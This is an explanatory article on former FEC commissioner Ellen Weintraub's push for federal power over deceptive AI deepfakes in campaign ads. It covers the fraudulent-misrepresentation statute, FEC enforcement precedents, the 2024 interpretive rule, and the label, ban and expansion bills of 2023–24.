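# Ellen Weintraub's calls for Congress to give the FEC power over AI election deception

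## What could the FEC do about a deceptive AI ad under existing law?

Ellen L. Weintraub is an American lawyer who was a Democratic member of the Federal Election Commission (FEC) from December 2002 to February 2025. The FEC is the US agency that administers federal campaign finance law and enforces it in civil cases. In 2023 and 2024, as deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video of people saying or doing things they never did) began to appear in campaign ads, Weintraub argued that the agency should act against the deceptive ones, but acknowledged that its legal power to do so was limited. The limits come mostly from one short section of a 1970s statute and from how the FEC interpreted it in a handful of cases about letters, a website and phone calls.

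Weintraub's official FEC biography, *Ellen L. Weintraub*, lists degrees from Yale College and Harvard Law School, a post as counsel to the House Ethics Committee, and private practice in Perkins Coie's political law group. She chaired the FEC in 2003, 2013 and 2019, and at the start of 2025. Her term expired in 2007, but commissioners stay until a successor takes office, and none did. In February 2025, President Donald Trump sent her a letter of dismissal, which she called illegal.

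The FEC has six seats, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. The commission needs four votes to open an investigation, go to court or adopt a rule, so neither party can act alone and a tied vote blocks action.

Even with four votes, the FEC cannot create a new offence. It draws its powers from the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA), which lets it make rules only as "necessary to carry out the provisions" of the Act. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, relied on that clause to argue against an AI rule. His *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* concluded that the agency could not regulate deceptive content, in AI ads or in any other medium, beyond what FECA already prohibits. As a general point about agencies, this is hard to contest. The dispute is over how much FECA already prohibits, which depends on 52 U.S.C. § 30124,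 the fraudulent misrepresentation provision.

### Two prohibitions in one section

The provision's heading in the U.S. Code (2021) is "Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority", and the offence is pretending to speak with someone else's authority. FECA has no general ban on lying about an opponent's record, however gross the lie.

Subsection (a), the candidate rule, has three elements. The offender must be a candidate for federal office, or a candidate's employee or agent. That person must fraudulently present himself, or a committee or organization he controls, as speaking or acting for another candidate or a political party. The misrepresentation must also concern "a matter which is damaging to such other candidate" or party. The word "such" means that the candidate harmed must be the one the offender pretended to represent.

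Subsection (b), the fundraising rule, covers far more people because it applies to anyone, including a political action committee (PAC) or an individual scammer. It covers far less conduct, however, because the same pretence breaks the rule only if its purpose is to solicit contributions or donations. It doesn't require proof that the message damaged the candidate. Both subsections also cover people who willfully and knowingly join a scheme to commit the fraud.

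The FEC's regulation, 11 C.F.R. § 110.16, repeats the statute almost word for word, so most of the useful detail is in the explanation the agency published with it. According to that explanation, *Disclaimers, Fraudulent Solicitation, Civil Penalties, and Personal Use of Campaign Funds* (2002), a "damaging" matter includes any communication meant to suppress votes for the impersonated candidate. The FEC presumes harm from the nature of the message, without requiring proof of financial loss and regardless of whether the victim wins. The agency's example is a candidate who sends letters containing damaging statements and falsely attributes them to an opponent.

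That example resembles the events that led to the candidate rule. Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic and Election Law Clinic (2023) trace the rule to Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign, which ran fake ads, in the name of the Democrat Edmund Muskie, that supported the Cuban government. Congress responded with a rule about candidates and their operatives because they had caused the problem.

Through the 1990s, the FEC could do nothing about strangers who raised money in a candidate's name, because they were not candidates or agents. The FEC repeatedly told Congress this in legislative recommendations published between 1997 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress added the fundraising rule, which extended the law to "any person". The extension covered only fundraising, so the FEC still could not act against an outsider who impersonated a candidate to cost him votes without asking for money. The candidate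 rule still had the same wording in the U.S. Code in March 2026.

### How the FEC read the provision

The FEC calls each enforcement case a Matter Under Review, or MUR. Anyone may file a complaint. The agency's lawyers then make a recommendation, and the commissioners vote on whether there is "reason to believe" a violation occurred. They must find that there is before the agency can investigate.

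MUR 5089, from a 2000 House race in California, comes closest to a textbook violation of the candidate rule. Republican Gloria Matta Tuchman's campaign mailed voters a letter on "Orange County Democrats" letterhead. Its three signers said they were "shocked and outraged" that the Democratic incumbent, Loretta Sanchez, planned a fundraiser at the Playboy Mansion, and suggested that voters consider Matta Tuchman instead. The envelope also carried the Democrats' name, and only small print on the back flap identified the real sender.

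The agency's lawyers thought the small-print disclaimer defeated the charge, but four commissioners, including Weintraub and Danny McDonald, disagreed. In their *Statement of Reasons* of April 2004, they accepted that a disclaimer usually negates the intent to deceive because it discloses the source. But they wrote that a disclaimer has to be effective, and that one a typical reader would probably overlook is not. They called violations of the provision "amongst the most egregious transgressions" of the Act and promised to make them a top enforcement priority.

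The FEC's *MUR #5089* records a 4–2 finding of reason to believe, which needed the Republican Michael Toner to join three Democrats. A separate motion to find that the campaign had also broken the ordinary disclaimer rules failed 3–3. The clearest precedent for the candidate rule still ended without a penalty. The commissioners agreed unanimously to take no further action because the case was old, the respondents seemed to have left federal politics, and some of them might have understood earlier decisions to mean that any disclaimer would do.

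One of those earlier decisions was MUR 3690. In 1992 the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), the campaign arm of House Republicans, circulated a mock letter signed "Congressman Larry LaRocco", in which the pretend LaRocco boasts about spending taxpayers' money and lunching with his favorite lobbyist. Although the letter put false words over a real congressman's name, the FEC found no fraud of the required kind. Weintraub and colleagues later explained that the letter was plainly satire, the disclaimer was directly beneath the text, and the return address and postage showed who had sent it.

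The outcome of MUR 6578 is harder to like. In 2012 Sam Aanestad and Doug LaMalfa were rivals for a California House seat when a website attacked Aanestad, an oral surgeon, over his professional background. Aanestad blamed LaMalfa's campaign, as the News & Review's *Web of deceit* reported. The Lassen County Times (2012), drawing on Aanestad's side, reported that LaMalfa's campaign manager had built the site and attributed it to another candidate in the race. If so, a campaign had lied about who was speaking in order to hurt an opponent. The FEC's 2014 analysis, which Cooksey quotes, still found no violation, because the damaged candidate was Aanestad and nothing on the site suggested that it came from him. The word "such" limits the candidate rule to messages that damage the same candidate they falsely claim to speak for, which makes the rule narrower than most readers would guess.

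These cases show why an honest payment disclaimer usually protects a deceptive ad from a finding of misrepresentation. Federal law requires campaign ads to name who paid for them, though this doesn't help viewers judge whether the footage is real. If the offence is hiding behind another candidate's name, a sponsor who is visibly named in the ad hasn't committed it, even if other things in the ad are false. Lee Goodman, a Republican commissioner, wrote in a 2018 policy statement that a proper disclaimer creates "a strong presumption against finding misrepresentation", though he allowed an exception where the text of a solicitation explicitly contradicts the disclaimer.

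The fundraising rule has a firmer record in court, and *FEC v. Novacek* is the main example. Jody Novacek, who had worked in telemarketing for political clients, set up a "Republican Victory Committee" in 2004 and hired a company whose call center in India called potential donors. Her scripts asked for help so that "Republicans can win", and her follow-up letters thanked people for supporting "the Republican Party". Nearly a hundred of the checks she deposited named the party, its national committee or the Bush–Cheney campaign. The calls brought in roughly $50,000. After the Republican National Committee ordered her to stop, she raised over $10,000 more in a second round. None of the money went to any candidate or party.

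In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for the FEC without a trial. It held that a solicitation can be fraudulent without an express lie if it was "reasonably calculated to deceive persons of ordinary prudence and comprehension". This test favors the agency because it depends on the whole impression a message leaves. According to the FEC's summary, the court imposed a civil penalty of $47,414.15, nearly six years after the first complaint.

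### One fake confession, four senders

Suppose a fake video shows a House candidate confessing to a crime. In the cases that follow, only who sends the video and how it is presented change, not the footage itself.

The case is easiest if the opponent's campaign presents the video as the victim's own message, with her logo and a line saying that her committee paid for it. The candidate rule clearly covers this, because the sender is a candidate or a candidate's agent, he is posing as the victim, and a false confession is an obvious way to cost her votes. The video would be a more polished version of the Orange County letter, and a truthful notice in tiny type would not excuse it.

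Proving who made the video could also be difficult. In 1998, a mailing and a telemarketing script targeting the California congresswoman Ellen Tauscher went out under the name of an "East Bay Democratic Committee". The FEC's lawyers recorded that the FBI could not discover who was responsible. The FEC later reached a conciliation agreement, a negotiated settlement, with a man named Adrian Plesha. An FEC brief (2010) dates the agreement to March 2004, more than five years after the election.

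The law also clearly covers a scammer who uses the video to raise money in the victim's name, for example by having the fake candidate confess and then beg supporters to keep her campaign alive. The fundraising rule applies to any person, and the scammer is posing as the candidate to collect contributions. The scammer may also face criminal charges, which the Justice Department can bring but the FEC cannot. The Campaign Legal Center (2024), a watchdog group, filed two complaints with the FEC that April alleging knowing and willful misrepresentation of campaign authority, and also referred them to the Justice Department.

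The limits of this rule are also unsettled. Two Republican commissioners wrote in 2021 that the fraud must concern the solicitor's identity or agency, so the rule doesn't cover a group that raises money under its own name and then misspends it. Commissioners also disagree about confusing solicitations. From August 2013 the NRCC ran what the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* called "attack microsites", which criticized at least 19 candidates and in nearly every case asked for money for the NRCC. The FEC's *MUR #6802* shows that commissioners split 2–2 on whether this broke the fundraising rule, so they made no finding. A scammer who plainly claims to be the candidate has a much weaker defense.

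The candidate rule does not apply to a PAC or nonprofit that runs the video to hurt the victim and is not a candidate's agent, even if it presents the confession as the victim's own message. The group would still have to include an accurate payment disclaimer where the law requires one, and a false disclaimer would violate the disclaimer rules. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that petitioned the FEC in July 2023 for a rule on deceptive AI content, conceded that no such rule could reach outside groups. That leaves a large gap, since one of the best-known early examples of the technique came from an outside group. Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic and Election Law Clinic noted that a PAC supporting Ron DeSantis fabricated Trump's voice for an attack ad in July 2023.

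The answer is different when an ad fraudulently asks for money, because the fundraising rule applies to any person. In MUR 6828, a group called Cal Voters for Honest Government paid for mailers, one of which reproduced a letter with candidate Joe Baca's signature. Baca and his committee told the FEC that the campaign had not created it. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* summarizes the complaint as alleging fraudulent solicitation of funds in Baca's name. The rule would not have applied if the group had used the signature only to turn voters against Baca.

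The law is in dispute when an opponent runs the fake confession openly, with an honest line at the end saying that his campaign paid for it. Cooksey argued that the provision does not cover such an ad, because the opponent has not pretended to be anyone else. He considered a false picture of what a rival said "more akin to defamation", which is a matter for state courts. Public Citizen answered that the deepfake is itself the impersonation, because the opponent's campaign is speaking through the victim's face and voice and so misrepresents itself as speaking for her. The Harvard clinics agreed that the provision covers an opponent's deepfake unless the ad clearly indicates that the content does not represent the victim's position.

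The precedents favor Cooksey. Under the LaMalfa decision, the ad must falsely appear to come from the person it harms, and the 2004 statement that Weintraub signed treats a visible disclaimer as a good defense in most cases. The clinics' Muskie analogy is also weaker than it looks. Nixon's fake ads seemed to come from Muskie, so they are a precedent for the disguised video rather than the open one. But none of the earlier cases involved a convincing recording. No reader was likely to take the LaRocco letter for the congressman's real words, and Cooksey himself wrote that the FEC had not yet considered an enforcement matter involving AI. A viewer of the fake confession could read the disclaimer, understand who bought the ad, and still believe that the victim had confessed.

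The FEC's interpretive rule *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), adopted in September of that year, calls the provision "technology neutral" and confirms that AI-assisted media can be a means of committing the fraud. It restates the test as whether the actor fraudulently holds himself out as acting for another candidate or party. It does not resolve whether an opponent does that when he fabricates a rival's words in an ad run under his own name, and Cooksey and Public Citizen disagree on this point.

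## What did Weintraub ask of Congress, and what did she think the FEC could already do?

As one of six commissioners, Weintraub took part in the FEC's long-running request that Congress widen the fraudulent misrepresentation provision. At the same time, she argued that the FEC should write a rule on deepfakes under the existing provision, and most of her public record on AI concerns this argument. There is little record of her personally asking Congress to give the FEC power over AI ads. The best-documented request is the commission's, and the FEC's published summaries of it don't mention AI.

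### The request to Congress

The FEC's official list of Weintraub's testimony includes two relevant appearances. She testified to the Committee on House Administration on September 20, 2023, six weeks after the FEC voted to take public comments on AI ads. On September 11, 2024, she testified at a forum on AI and elections with leaders of the FEC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting. The FEC's weekly digest, *Week of September 9* (2024), lists her at a roundtable on the same subject with members of Congress at the Capitol that day. So she discussed AI with legislators in person, but neither the list nor the digest records what she asked them to do. None of the op-eds and broadcast interviews on the list has AI in its title, though she may have raised the subject in some of them.

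From time to time, the FEC votes on legislative recommendations, a list of changes to the law that it sends to Congress. According to *Commission transmits 2023 legislative recommendations* (Baker, 2023), the commissioners unanimously approved a list on December 14, 2023 that asked Congress to "expand the fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority prohibition" and, in a separate item, to ban fraudulent PAC practices.

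The FEC put both items in its second tier, which it called "priority" recommendations. The four "highest priority" recommendations were a reporting threshold for contributions that pass through an intermediary, higher pay for commissioners and senior staff, and two changes to the ban on foreign money. A year later, after a presidential election and a long public argument about deepfakes, the misrepresentation request was still in the second tier. *Commission transmits 2024 legislative recommendations* (Garr, 2024) reports that the FEC approved that year's list on December 12, 2024, in another unanimous vote.

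An earlier version of the request also predates the technology. In December 2015, when Weintraub was already a veteran commissioner, the FEC unanimously asked Congress to extend the candidate rule to any person who would disrupt a campaign by such means, according to the law firm Bricker's *FEC issues 2015 legislative recommendations*. Congress had made the same kind of extension for fundraising in 2002.

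The 2015 proposal would have changed who the rule applied to, but not what conduct it prohibited. It would have covered a PAC that posed as a candidate to damage her. A PAC that ran fabricated footage of her under its own name would still have had a good defense, because it had not pretended to be anyone else. If the FEC requested the same change in 2023 and 2024, it was asking for something useful against AI deception but much narrower than a power to police deceptive AI ads.

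That narrowness helps explain why Republicans could support it. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* reported that at a meeting in June 2023, the Republican commissioner Allen Dickerson said the FEC had asked Congress to expand its authority "with my full support". In August he said that Congress had ignored the request, which he thought it had the right to do. Dickerson and Weintraub therefore agreed that the statute should be wider, but disagreed about what the FEC should do under the existing one.

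### "It is possible that we can solve some of them"

Public Citizen first petitioned the FEC in May 2023. The commissioners vote first on whether to publish a petition for comment, then on whether to open a rulemaking, and then on the text of a rule. In June the petition failed at the first step on a 3–3 vote, with all three Republicans opposed. Dickerson said that Public Citizen should "take this up with Congress", according to Evers-Hillstrom in *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators' Scrutiny*. The Democrats answered that the FEC usually at least takes comments, and that comments could help it decide whether it had the authority to act.

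The Democrats were less united than the tie suggested. Dara Lindenbaum, the Democrat who then chaired the commission, voted to take comments but shared Dickerson's doubts that the FEC had jurisdiction. "I'm skeptical that we do," she told the meeting, according to Roll Call. She thought the process was worthwhile because commenters might have ideas that would help the FEC or Congress. Weintraub also voted to take comments but, unlike Lindenbaum, went on to support the rule itself.

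Public Citizen filed again on July 13, after fixing what the Republicans called a technical omission. In the new petition, as Cooksey quotes it, the group asked the FEC to declare that the candidate rule applies when candidates or their agents misrepresent opponents through deliberately false AI content. Ads would be exempt if they carried a clear and conspicuous notice that AI generated the content and that the events shown were not real.

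On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 6–0 to take comments. Roll Call's *Effort to regulate 'deepfake' political ads moves forward* (2023) quotes Weintraub at that meeting: "I don't pretend that the FEC can solve all of the problems" with AI, "but it is possible that we can solve some of them." She kept to this modest claim for the next thirteen months.

Dickerson also voted yes, but he explained at the meeting why he expected to vote no later. He said there was "absolutely nothing special about deepfakes" and that the means of a fraud should not matter. According to Axios' *FEC eyes use of AI in campaigns*, he said that federal law does not stop candidates from making false claims about what an opponent has said or done. Roll Call quotes him as saying that lying about someone's private conversations or posting a doctored document would already violate the statute if the aim was to deceive.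 On its own, that remark sounds like a concession to Public Citizen, but he seems to have been arguing that if the provision covered a deepfake, it would also have to cover every forged memo and invented quotation, and the FEC had never read it that way.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a rule only for AI. Weintraub's side could reply that a convincing fake recording differs from an invented quotation because viewers take it as the victim's own speech. But that reply depends on how realistic the fake is, not on whether AI made it. A skilled voice actor or a careful edit could have the same effect.

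The comment period drew more than 2,000 responses, and The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* describes the main arguments about the FEC's authority. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the infectious disease official whom many Republicans disliked, and both sides cited them. Public Citizen argued that a rule limited to candidates would still be useful, since a candidate's campaign had already spread a deepfake. The Republican National Committee replied that the images broke no law as long as the DeSantis campaign did not impersonate Trump or claim to act for his campaign.

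The example supports the Republican committee's argument better. Public Citizen's theory was that a campaign using a deepfake speaks through its opponent's face and voice. But a still picture of a hug has no audio, and it is hard to say that DeSantis's staff were speaking for Trump when they posted it. A fake audio confession would have been a fairer test of the theory.

### Two agencies, each with part of the job

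In May 2024 Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, proposed that television and radio stations tell audiences when a political ad contained AI-generated content. The proposal dealt only with disclosure and did not cover ads that ran solely online. It divided the FEC's two senior officers. On June 3 Cooksey wrote to Rosenworcel that the plan would infringe on the FEC's jurisdiction and could cause confusion before the election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*. SHOOTonline's *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads* reports that he also warned of "irreconcilable conflicts" between the agencies that might end up in federal court. Brendan Carr, a Republican FCC commissioner, agreed with him and voted against the proposal.

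Three days after Cooksey's letter, Weintraub (2024), by then the FEC's vice chair, sent her own. She wrote that "no one agency currently has the jurisdiction or capacity" to deal with every aspect of AI in elections, so the FEC and FCC should both make rules "within our respective jurisdictions". She noted that Congress had specifically authorized the FCC to regulate certain disclaimers on certain political ads, and she deferred to Rosenworcel on how far the FCC's other powers went. She thought the public would benefit from knowing when an ad used AI.

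The letter is the fullest account in her own words of how she saw the gap in the law. She described a shortage of power, but instead of appealing to Congress, she proposed that two agencies use the powers they already had. The FCC's rule would have required a notice on broadcast ads, including those from outside groups, and the FEC's would have defined when a candidate's deepfake was fraud. Neither rule would have covered an outside group's online deepfake.

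Cooksey maintained that the FEC had no power to regulate AI content beyond the existing fraud provision, and also that the FCC would be intruding on the FEC's authority if it required a label. These claims are compatible, because an agency may have exclusive charge of a subject and still lack a particular power over it that only Congress can grant. But together they meant that no federal agency could act on most deceptive AI ads until Congress passed a law. Weintraub wrote her letter to try to avoid that result.

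### The vote of September 19, 2024

On August 8, 2024, the three Republicans formally proposed closing Public Citizen's petition without a rule. In their memorandum, *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)*, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024) asked for a vote a week later. Cooksey told Axios that the FEC should "wait for direction from Congress" and study how campaigns actually used AI. Weintraub told Axios that the FEC's authority in this area "is limited, but it's not nonexistent", and that the commission "can and should conduct a rulemaking".

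The commission held the item over twice. Bloomberg Law's *US Election Officials to Decide on Rules for AI-Created Ads* (2024) reported that Cooksey and Lindenbaum announced at the end of August that they were working toward a "consensus resolution". That effort produced a draft interpretive rule, which the Democrats Shana Broussard and Lindenbaum and the Republicans Dickerson and James "Trey" Trainor submitted on September 10 in *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)* (2024). The same four also offered a new draft of the notice that would close the petition, which the FEC's *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024) lists beside the Republicans' original. Weintraub did not sponsor either document.

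The FEC's (2024) press release after the meeting confirms that the commission approved both documents but gives no vote counts. Torchinsky and Roberts (2024), in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, report that the commission voted 3–1, with two abstentions, not to open a rulemaking, and then approved each document 5–1. Both are lawyers at Holtzman Vogel, which had filed a comment stressing how narrow the provision was. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) also reports a 5–1 vote and names Weintraub as the only commissioner against the notice.

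Torchinsky and Roberts do not say how each commissioner voted on the rulemaking. Most likely, the three Republicans opposed it, Weintraub supported it, and Lindenbaum and Broussard abstained. This fits Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes*, which reports that Lindenbaum and Broussard, the other two Democrats, had declined to support the petition and helped write the compromise. Their votes would not have been enough anyway, because the commission had only three Democrats.

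Weintraub issued a statement the same day. As The Regulatory Review summarizes it, she was alarmed at the spread of deepfakes in politics and thought the FEC could have had a rule before the November election if it had moved faster. She acknowledged the statute's limits but listed questions the FEC could have answered within them: how to identify a fraudulent misrepresentation, what part disclaimers play, and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law.

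Her point about timing is fair, since comments closed in October 2023, nearly a year before the vote, and the Republicans then cited the approaching election as one reason not to act. But a faster schedule would not have produced a fourth vote.

### Did the pending bills prove that the FEC lacked the power?

Cooksey's most pointed argument relied on several bills introduced in Congress that would let the FEC act against deceptive AI content or require labels on it. He reasoned that Congress would not need to grant that power if the agency already had it, and that a rule would mean "exercising authority it does not yet have".

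Cooksey's argument works against a general power over deceptive AI ads. Two of the bills he named would have banned certain deceptive AI content by any person, and a third would have had the FEC write special disclaimer rules, none of which existing law does. But Weintraub claimed only a narrower power, and the bills are weak evidence about that. A bill that covers everyone also covers candidates, whether or not an older statute already reaches some of what they do, and legislators sometimes write a new law to settle a doubt. Not all members of Congress shared Cooksey's view of the existing provision, since fifty of them had signed a letter in 2023 urging the FEC to take up the petition.

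The FEC's own recommendations are better evidence, because they come from the officials who apply the statute. Dickerson argued in June 2023 that because the commission had asked Congress for more authority, it could police only the two existing kinds of fraud until Congress agreed. Cooksey later made a similar argument from the bills. But the 2015 request concerned people the candidate rule doesn't cover, so the commissioners conceded nothing about how the rule applies to a candidate who uses a deepfake.

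Trainor objected on different grounds. In *Artificial intelligence is free speech, let's treat it that way* (Washington Examiner, 2024), he argued that the FEC lacked authority and that Congress would be unwise to grant it. He wrote that the agency had struggled for decades to apply campaign finance law to the internet and that AI would be harder. He asked how much AI in an ad would be too much, and whether it would matter what data had trained the model.

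These questions would matter to someone writing a rule about AI use in general, but they have little to do with Public Citizen's proposal, which depended on whether a campaign had deliberately shown an opponent doing something that never happened. Whether voters believe a fake confession doesn't depend on the data behind it. Cooksey's worry about where fraud ends and parody begins is more relevant, since the FEC would have to draw that line in any deepfake case. Weintraub wanted the FEC to draw it in advance, through a rulemaking with public comment. The majority preferred to wait for complaints, and the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) commits the agency to applying the provision "on a case-by-case basis".

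Lindenbaum and Broussard are harder for Weintraub to answer because they shared her concern about deepfakes. In their joint *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024), they called the compromise "a small piece of the puzzle" and said it gave the clarity people had asked for before the election. They hoped Congress would pass "more comprehensive solutions" and pointed to bipartisan bills that a Senate committee had approved that summer. This is a plainer public appeal to Congress than anything in Weintraub's letter to the FCC or her remarks to Axios.

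Their case for compromise was realistic, since Weintraub lacked the votes for anything stronger and the compromise put a bipartisan majority on record that using AI is no defense to a charge of fraudulent misrepresentation. The claim about clarity is less convincing. Dickerson had said a year earlier that the means of a fraud were irrelevant, and Trainor accepted that the FEC would pursue impersonators who used AI. The compromise stated what the Republicans already believed and did not address the question that divided them from Public Citizen. The interpretive rule also "does not bind the Commission or any members of the general public".

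### Using a narrow law while asking for a wider one

Asking for a broader statute is consistent with applying the present one as far as it goes. Dickerson did both, and Public Citizen acknowledged that a rule under the existing provision would be no "panacea". It is harder to determine how far the present law goes, and Weintraub's three unanswered questions cover two different kinds of rule.

Under one kind of rule, a candidate's deepfake of an opponent would have been fraudulent even if the candidate's campaign openly paid for the ad. To write that rule, the FEC would have had to adopt Public Citizen's reading despite the LaMalfa decision, and a court might well have agreed with Cooksey that the agency was creating a new prohibition.

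The FEC would have been on much safer ground explaining what evidence shows an intent to deceive, and how prominent a disclaimer on a fake video must be before viewers can tell who is really speaking. Weintraub and three colleagues had begun that work in 2004 with their statement on small-print disclaimers. Cooksey himself agreed that the candidate rule already covers some AI ads, and the statute allows rules needed to carry out its provisions. For rules like these, "limited, but not nonexistent" fairly describes the FEC's power.

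Leaving such questions to individual cases can make the rules harder to enforce. The FEC had already dropped the Orange County letter case partly because its earlier decisions might have misled the senders about disclaimers. After September 2024, a campaign that ran a deepfake above a legible line naming its sponsor could make a similar argument, because the FEC still had not said whether that line was enough.

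## Which bills of 2023 and 2024 would have supplied the missing power?

By September 2024, the law had two gaps. The FEC could not act against an outsider who posed as a candidate to damage her but did not ask for money, and it had not settled whether fabricated footage in an openly sponsored ad counts as fraud. The Congressional Research Service lists twelve bills from 2023 and 2024 that proposed remedies, several of them House and Senate versions of the same text. The main ones would have required a label, banned deceptive content, or widened the fraudulent misrepresentation provision. Trevor Potter, a former FEC chairman who founded the Campaign Legal Center, recommended all three approaches to the Senate Rules Committee (*Statement of Trevor Potter*, 2023).

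### Requiring a label

The first bill to require AI labels was the *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023). Yvette Clarke introduced it in the House as H.R. 3044 on May 2, and Amy Klobuchar, Cory Booker and Michael Bennet introduced the Senate version, S. 1596, on May 15. All four are Democrats, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Introduction of the REAL Political Ads Act* (2023).

Under the bill, ads that must already name their sponsor would also have had to disclose any image or video footage made wholly or partly with generative AI. The requirement would have applied regardless of the sponsor's intentions or the effect on viewers, so a campaign that used AI to draw a cloudy sky would have needed the same notice as one that faked a confession. A radio ad with a cloned voice would have needed no notice, because the requirement covered only images and footage. Yet another paragraph of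 the bill explained how to read the notice aloud in an audio ad. The FEC would have had 120 days to write rules, including a definition of AI-generated content. The bill added no new penalty, so the FEC would have enforced the notice like any other disclaimer.

Klobuchar's next label bill fixed most of these problems. She introduced the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024*, S. 3875, with the Republican Lisa Murkowski in March 2024, and the Democrat Joseph Morelle sponsored the House version, H.R. 8668. It covered audio as well as images and video, and it exempted minor changes, such as cropping or color editing, that would not fundamentally change a reasonable person's understanding. It applied to paid ads that urged a vote for or against a candidate, asked for contributions, or referred to a candidate from 120 days before the primary until the general election. Using a candidate's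 voice or likeness counted as referring to the candidate, so the rule also covered deepfakes that left out the candidate's name.

The bill also gave sponsors a sure way to comply. A video with sound would comply if it showed a written notice throughout and a voice said that the named payer "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication".

S. 3875 would also have strengthened the FEC's enforcement powers. The reported text would have let the agency set a schedule of fines of up to $50,000 per ad, and a person who failed to answer a complaint in time would have admitted its factual allegations. If the FEC did not act on a complaint, the person who filed it could have gone to court after 45 days instead of 120. The FEC would have had 90 days to write rules, but the labelling duty would have taken effect even without them, so a deadlocked commission could not have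 delayed it.

Even a well-enforced labeling requirement would have let the sponsor run the fake confession with a notice that it used AI, without saying that the candidate never confessed. Public Citizen's petition had asked for more, exempting an ad only if a notice disclosed both the use of AI and that the events shown were not real.

### Banning the content

Klobuchar also led the main bill to ban deceptive content, the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), S. 2770. Her cosponsors were the Democrats Chris Coons and Michael Bennet and the Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins. Derek Kilmer, a Democrat, sponsored a House version in 2024.

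The ban applied to any person, political committee or other entity that knowingly distributed prohibited material to influence an election or solicit funds, whether or not they paid to distribute it. It covered only material that was made or altered with AI, looked or sounded authentic, and would mislead a reasonable person. The material could mislead by giving a fundamentally different impression from the unaltered recording, or by making the person believe that someone had said or done something they had not.

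This test doesn't require the sender to pretend to speak for the victim, so it avoids the dispute between Cooksey and Public Citizen, and a truthful statement of who paid for the message would be a weak defense. A large notice that the scene is fake might be a better defense, because a reasonable viewer would then have no reason to believe the scene, but the bill doesn't settle this. The bill also bans only "materially" deceptive media without defining "materially".

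Satire and parody were exempt. Broadcasters could show a deepfake in genuine news coverage if they made clear that its authenticity was in question, and newspapers and online publications could do so if they said it did not accurately represent the candidate.

Victims would have been mainly responsible for enforcing the ban. A candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution, a request that would take priority over other cases, and could sue for damages. The candidate would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits, and the court could make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. The original bill treated every violation as defamation *per se*, which generally means a plaintiff doesn't have to prove harm, but the committee's version dropped that clause. The bill never mentions the FEC, but it would have added the ban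 to FECA, so the agency could presumably have taken complaints and written rules under its general powers.

The *Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act* (2023), H.R. 4611, would have given the FEC a larger role, but on a much narrower subject. LegiScan's *US HB4611* (2023) lists Adriano Espaillat and nine other Democrats as sponsors. The bill covered paid ads from any sender that used AI to imitate a candidate's voice within 90 days of a general election or 60 days of a primary. It applied only if the sender knew the audio was a false AI creation, or recklessly disregarded whether it was genuine, and also intended to injure the candidate's reputation or trick someone into voting against the candidate. The bill would not have prohibited the images of Trump hugging Fauci because they had no sound.

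The bill exempted any ad that carried a clear notice that the candidate had not spoken the words. It also exempted news outlets, internet platforms and stations paid to air the ad. Satire was exempt only if it was "clearly" satire "as determined by the Commission", and the FEC had 90 days to write rules on how to recognize it. The agency would have had to draw the line between fraud and parody that worried Cooksey. The bill gave candidates no right to sue, but a knowing and willful violation could bring up to two years in prison.

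Some bills gave the FEC no role. The FAIR Elections Act of July 2024 would have banned knowingly distributing false AI-generated election media to mislead voters or intimidate officials. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and proposals, records that the bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General.

### Widening the existing provision

Adam Schiff, then a Democratic congressman, introduced the *AI Ads Act* (2024), H.R. 9639, on September 17, 2024, two days before the FEC closed Public Citizen's petition. In *Bipartisan group of lawmakers convinced AI legislation to break through Congressional deadlock*, Merica (2024) of the Associated Press described this bill without giving its title and named Schiff, Kilmer and the Republicans Brian Fitzpatrick and Lori Chavez-DeRemer as its sponsors. The Congressional Record (2024) for September 17 lists Schiff and eighteen cosponsors, all Democrats,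 but a later list from the legislative database Legiplex includes both Republicans.

The bill proposed two changes. The first would have specified, in both the candidate rule and the fundraising rule, that misrepresentation includes the use of AI-generated content. This would have changed little, since even the Republican commissioners accepted that it did not matter how a fraud was carried out.

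The second change does not mention AI but would have had a much larger effect. It deleted the words that limit the candidate rule to candidates and their agents, so the rule would cover anyone, and it removed the requirement that the message concern a damaging matter. It also covered people who pretend to speak for a "real or fictitious political committee or organization", which would include a sender who invents an official-sounding group.

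Removing the damage requirement would also have removed the word "such", which decided the LaMalfa case. The conduct alleged in that case would have violated the amended rule.

The bill had no separate exceptions for satire or news and gave candidates no right to sue. The FEC would have enforced it through its usual civil process. A violation would still have had to be fraudulent, a requirement that already protects obvious parody, as the LaRocco letter shows. The bill also left in dispute whether the law covered deepfakes that people sent openly under their own names, because a sender still had to misrepresent himself as speaking for someone else.

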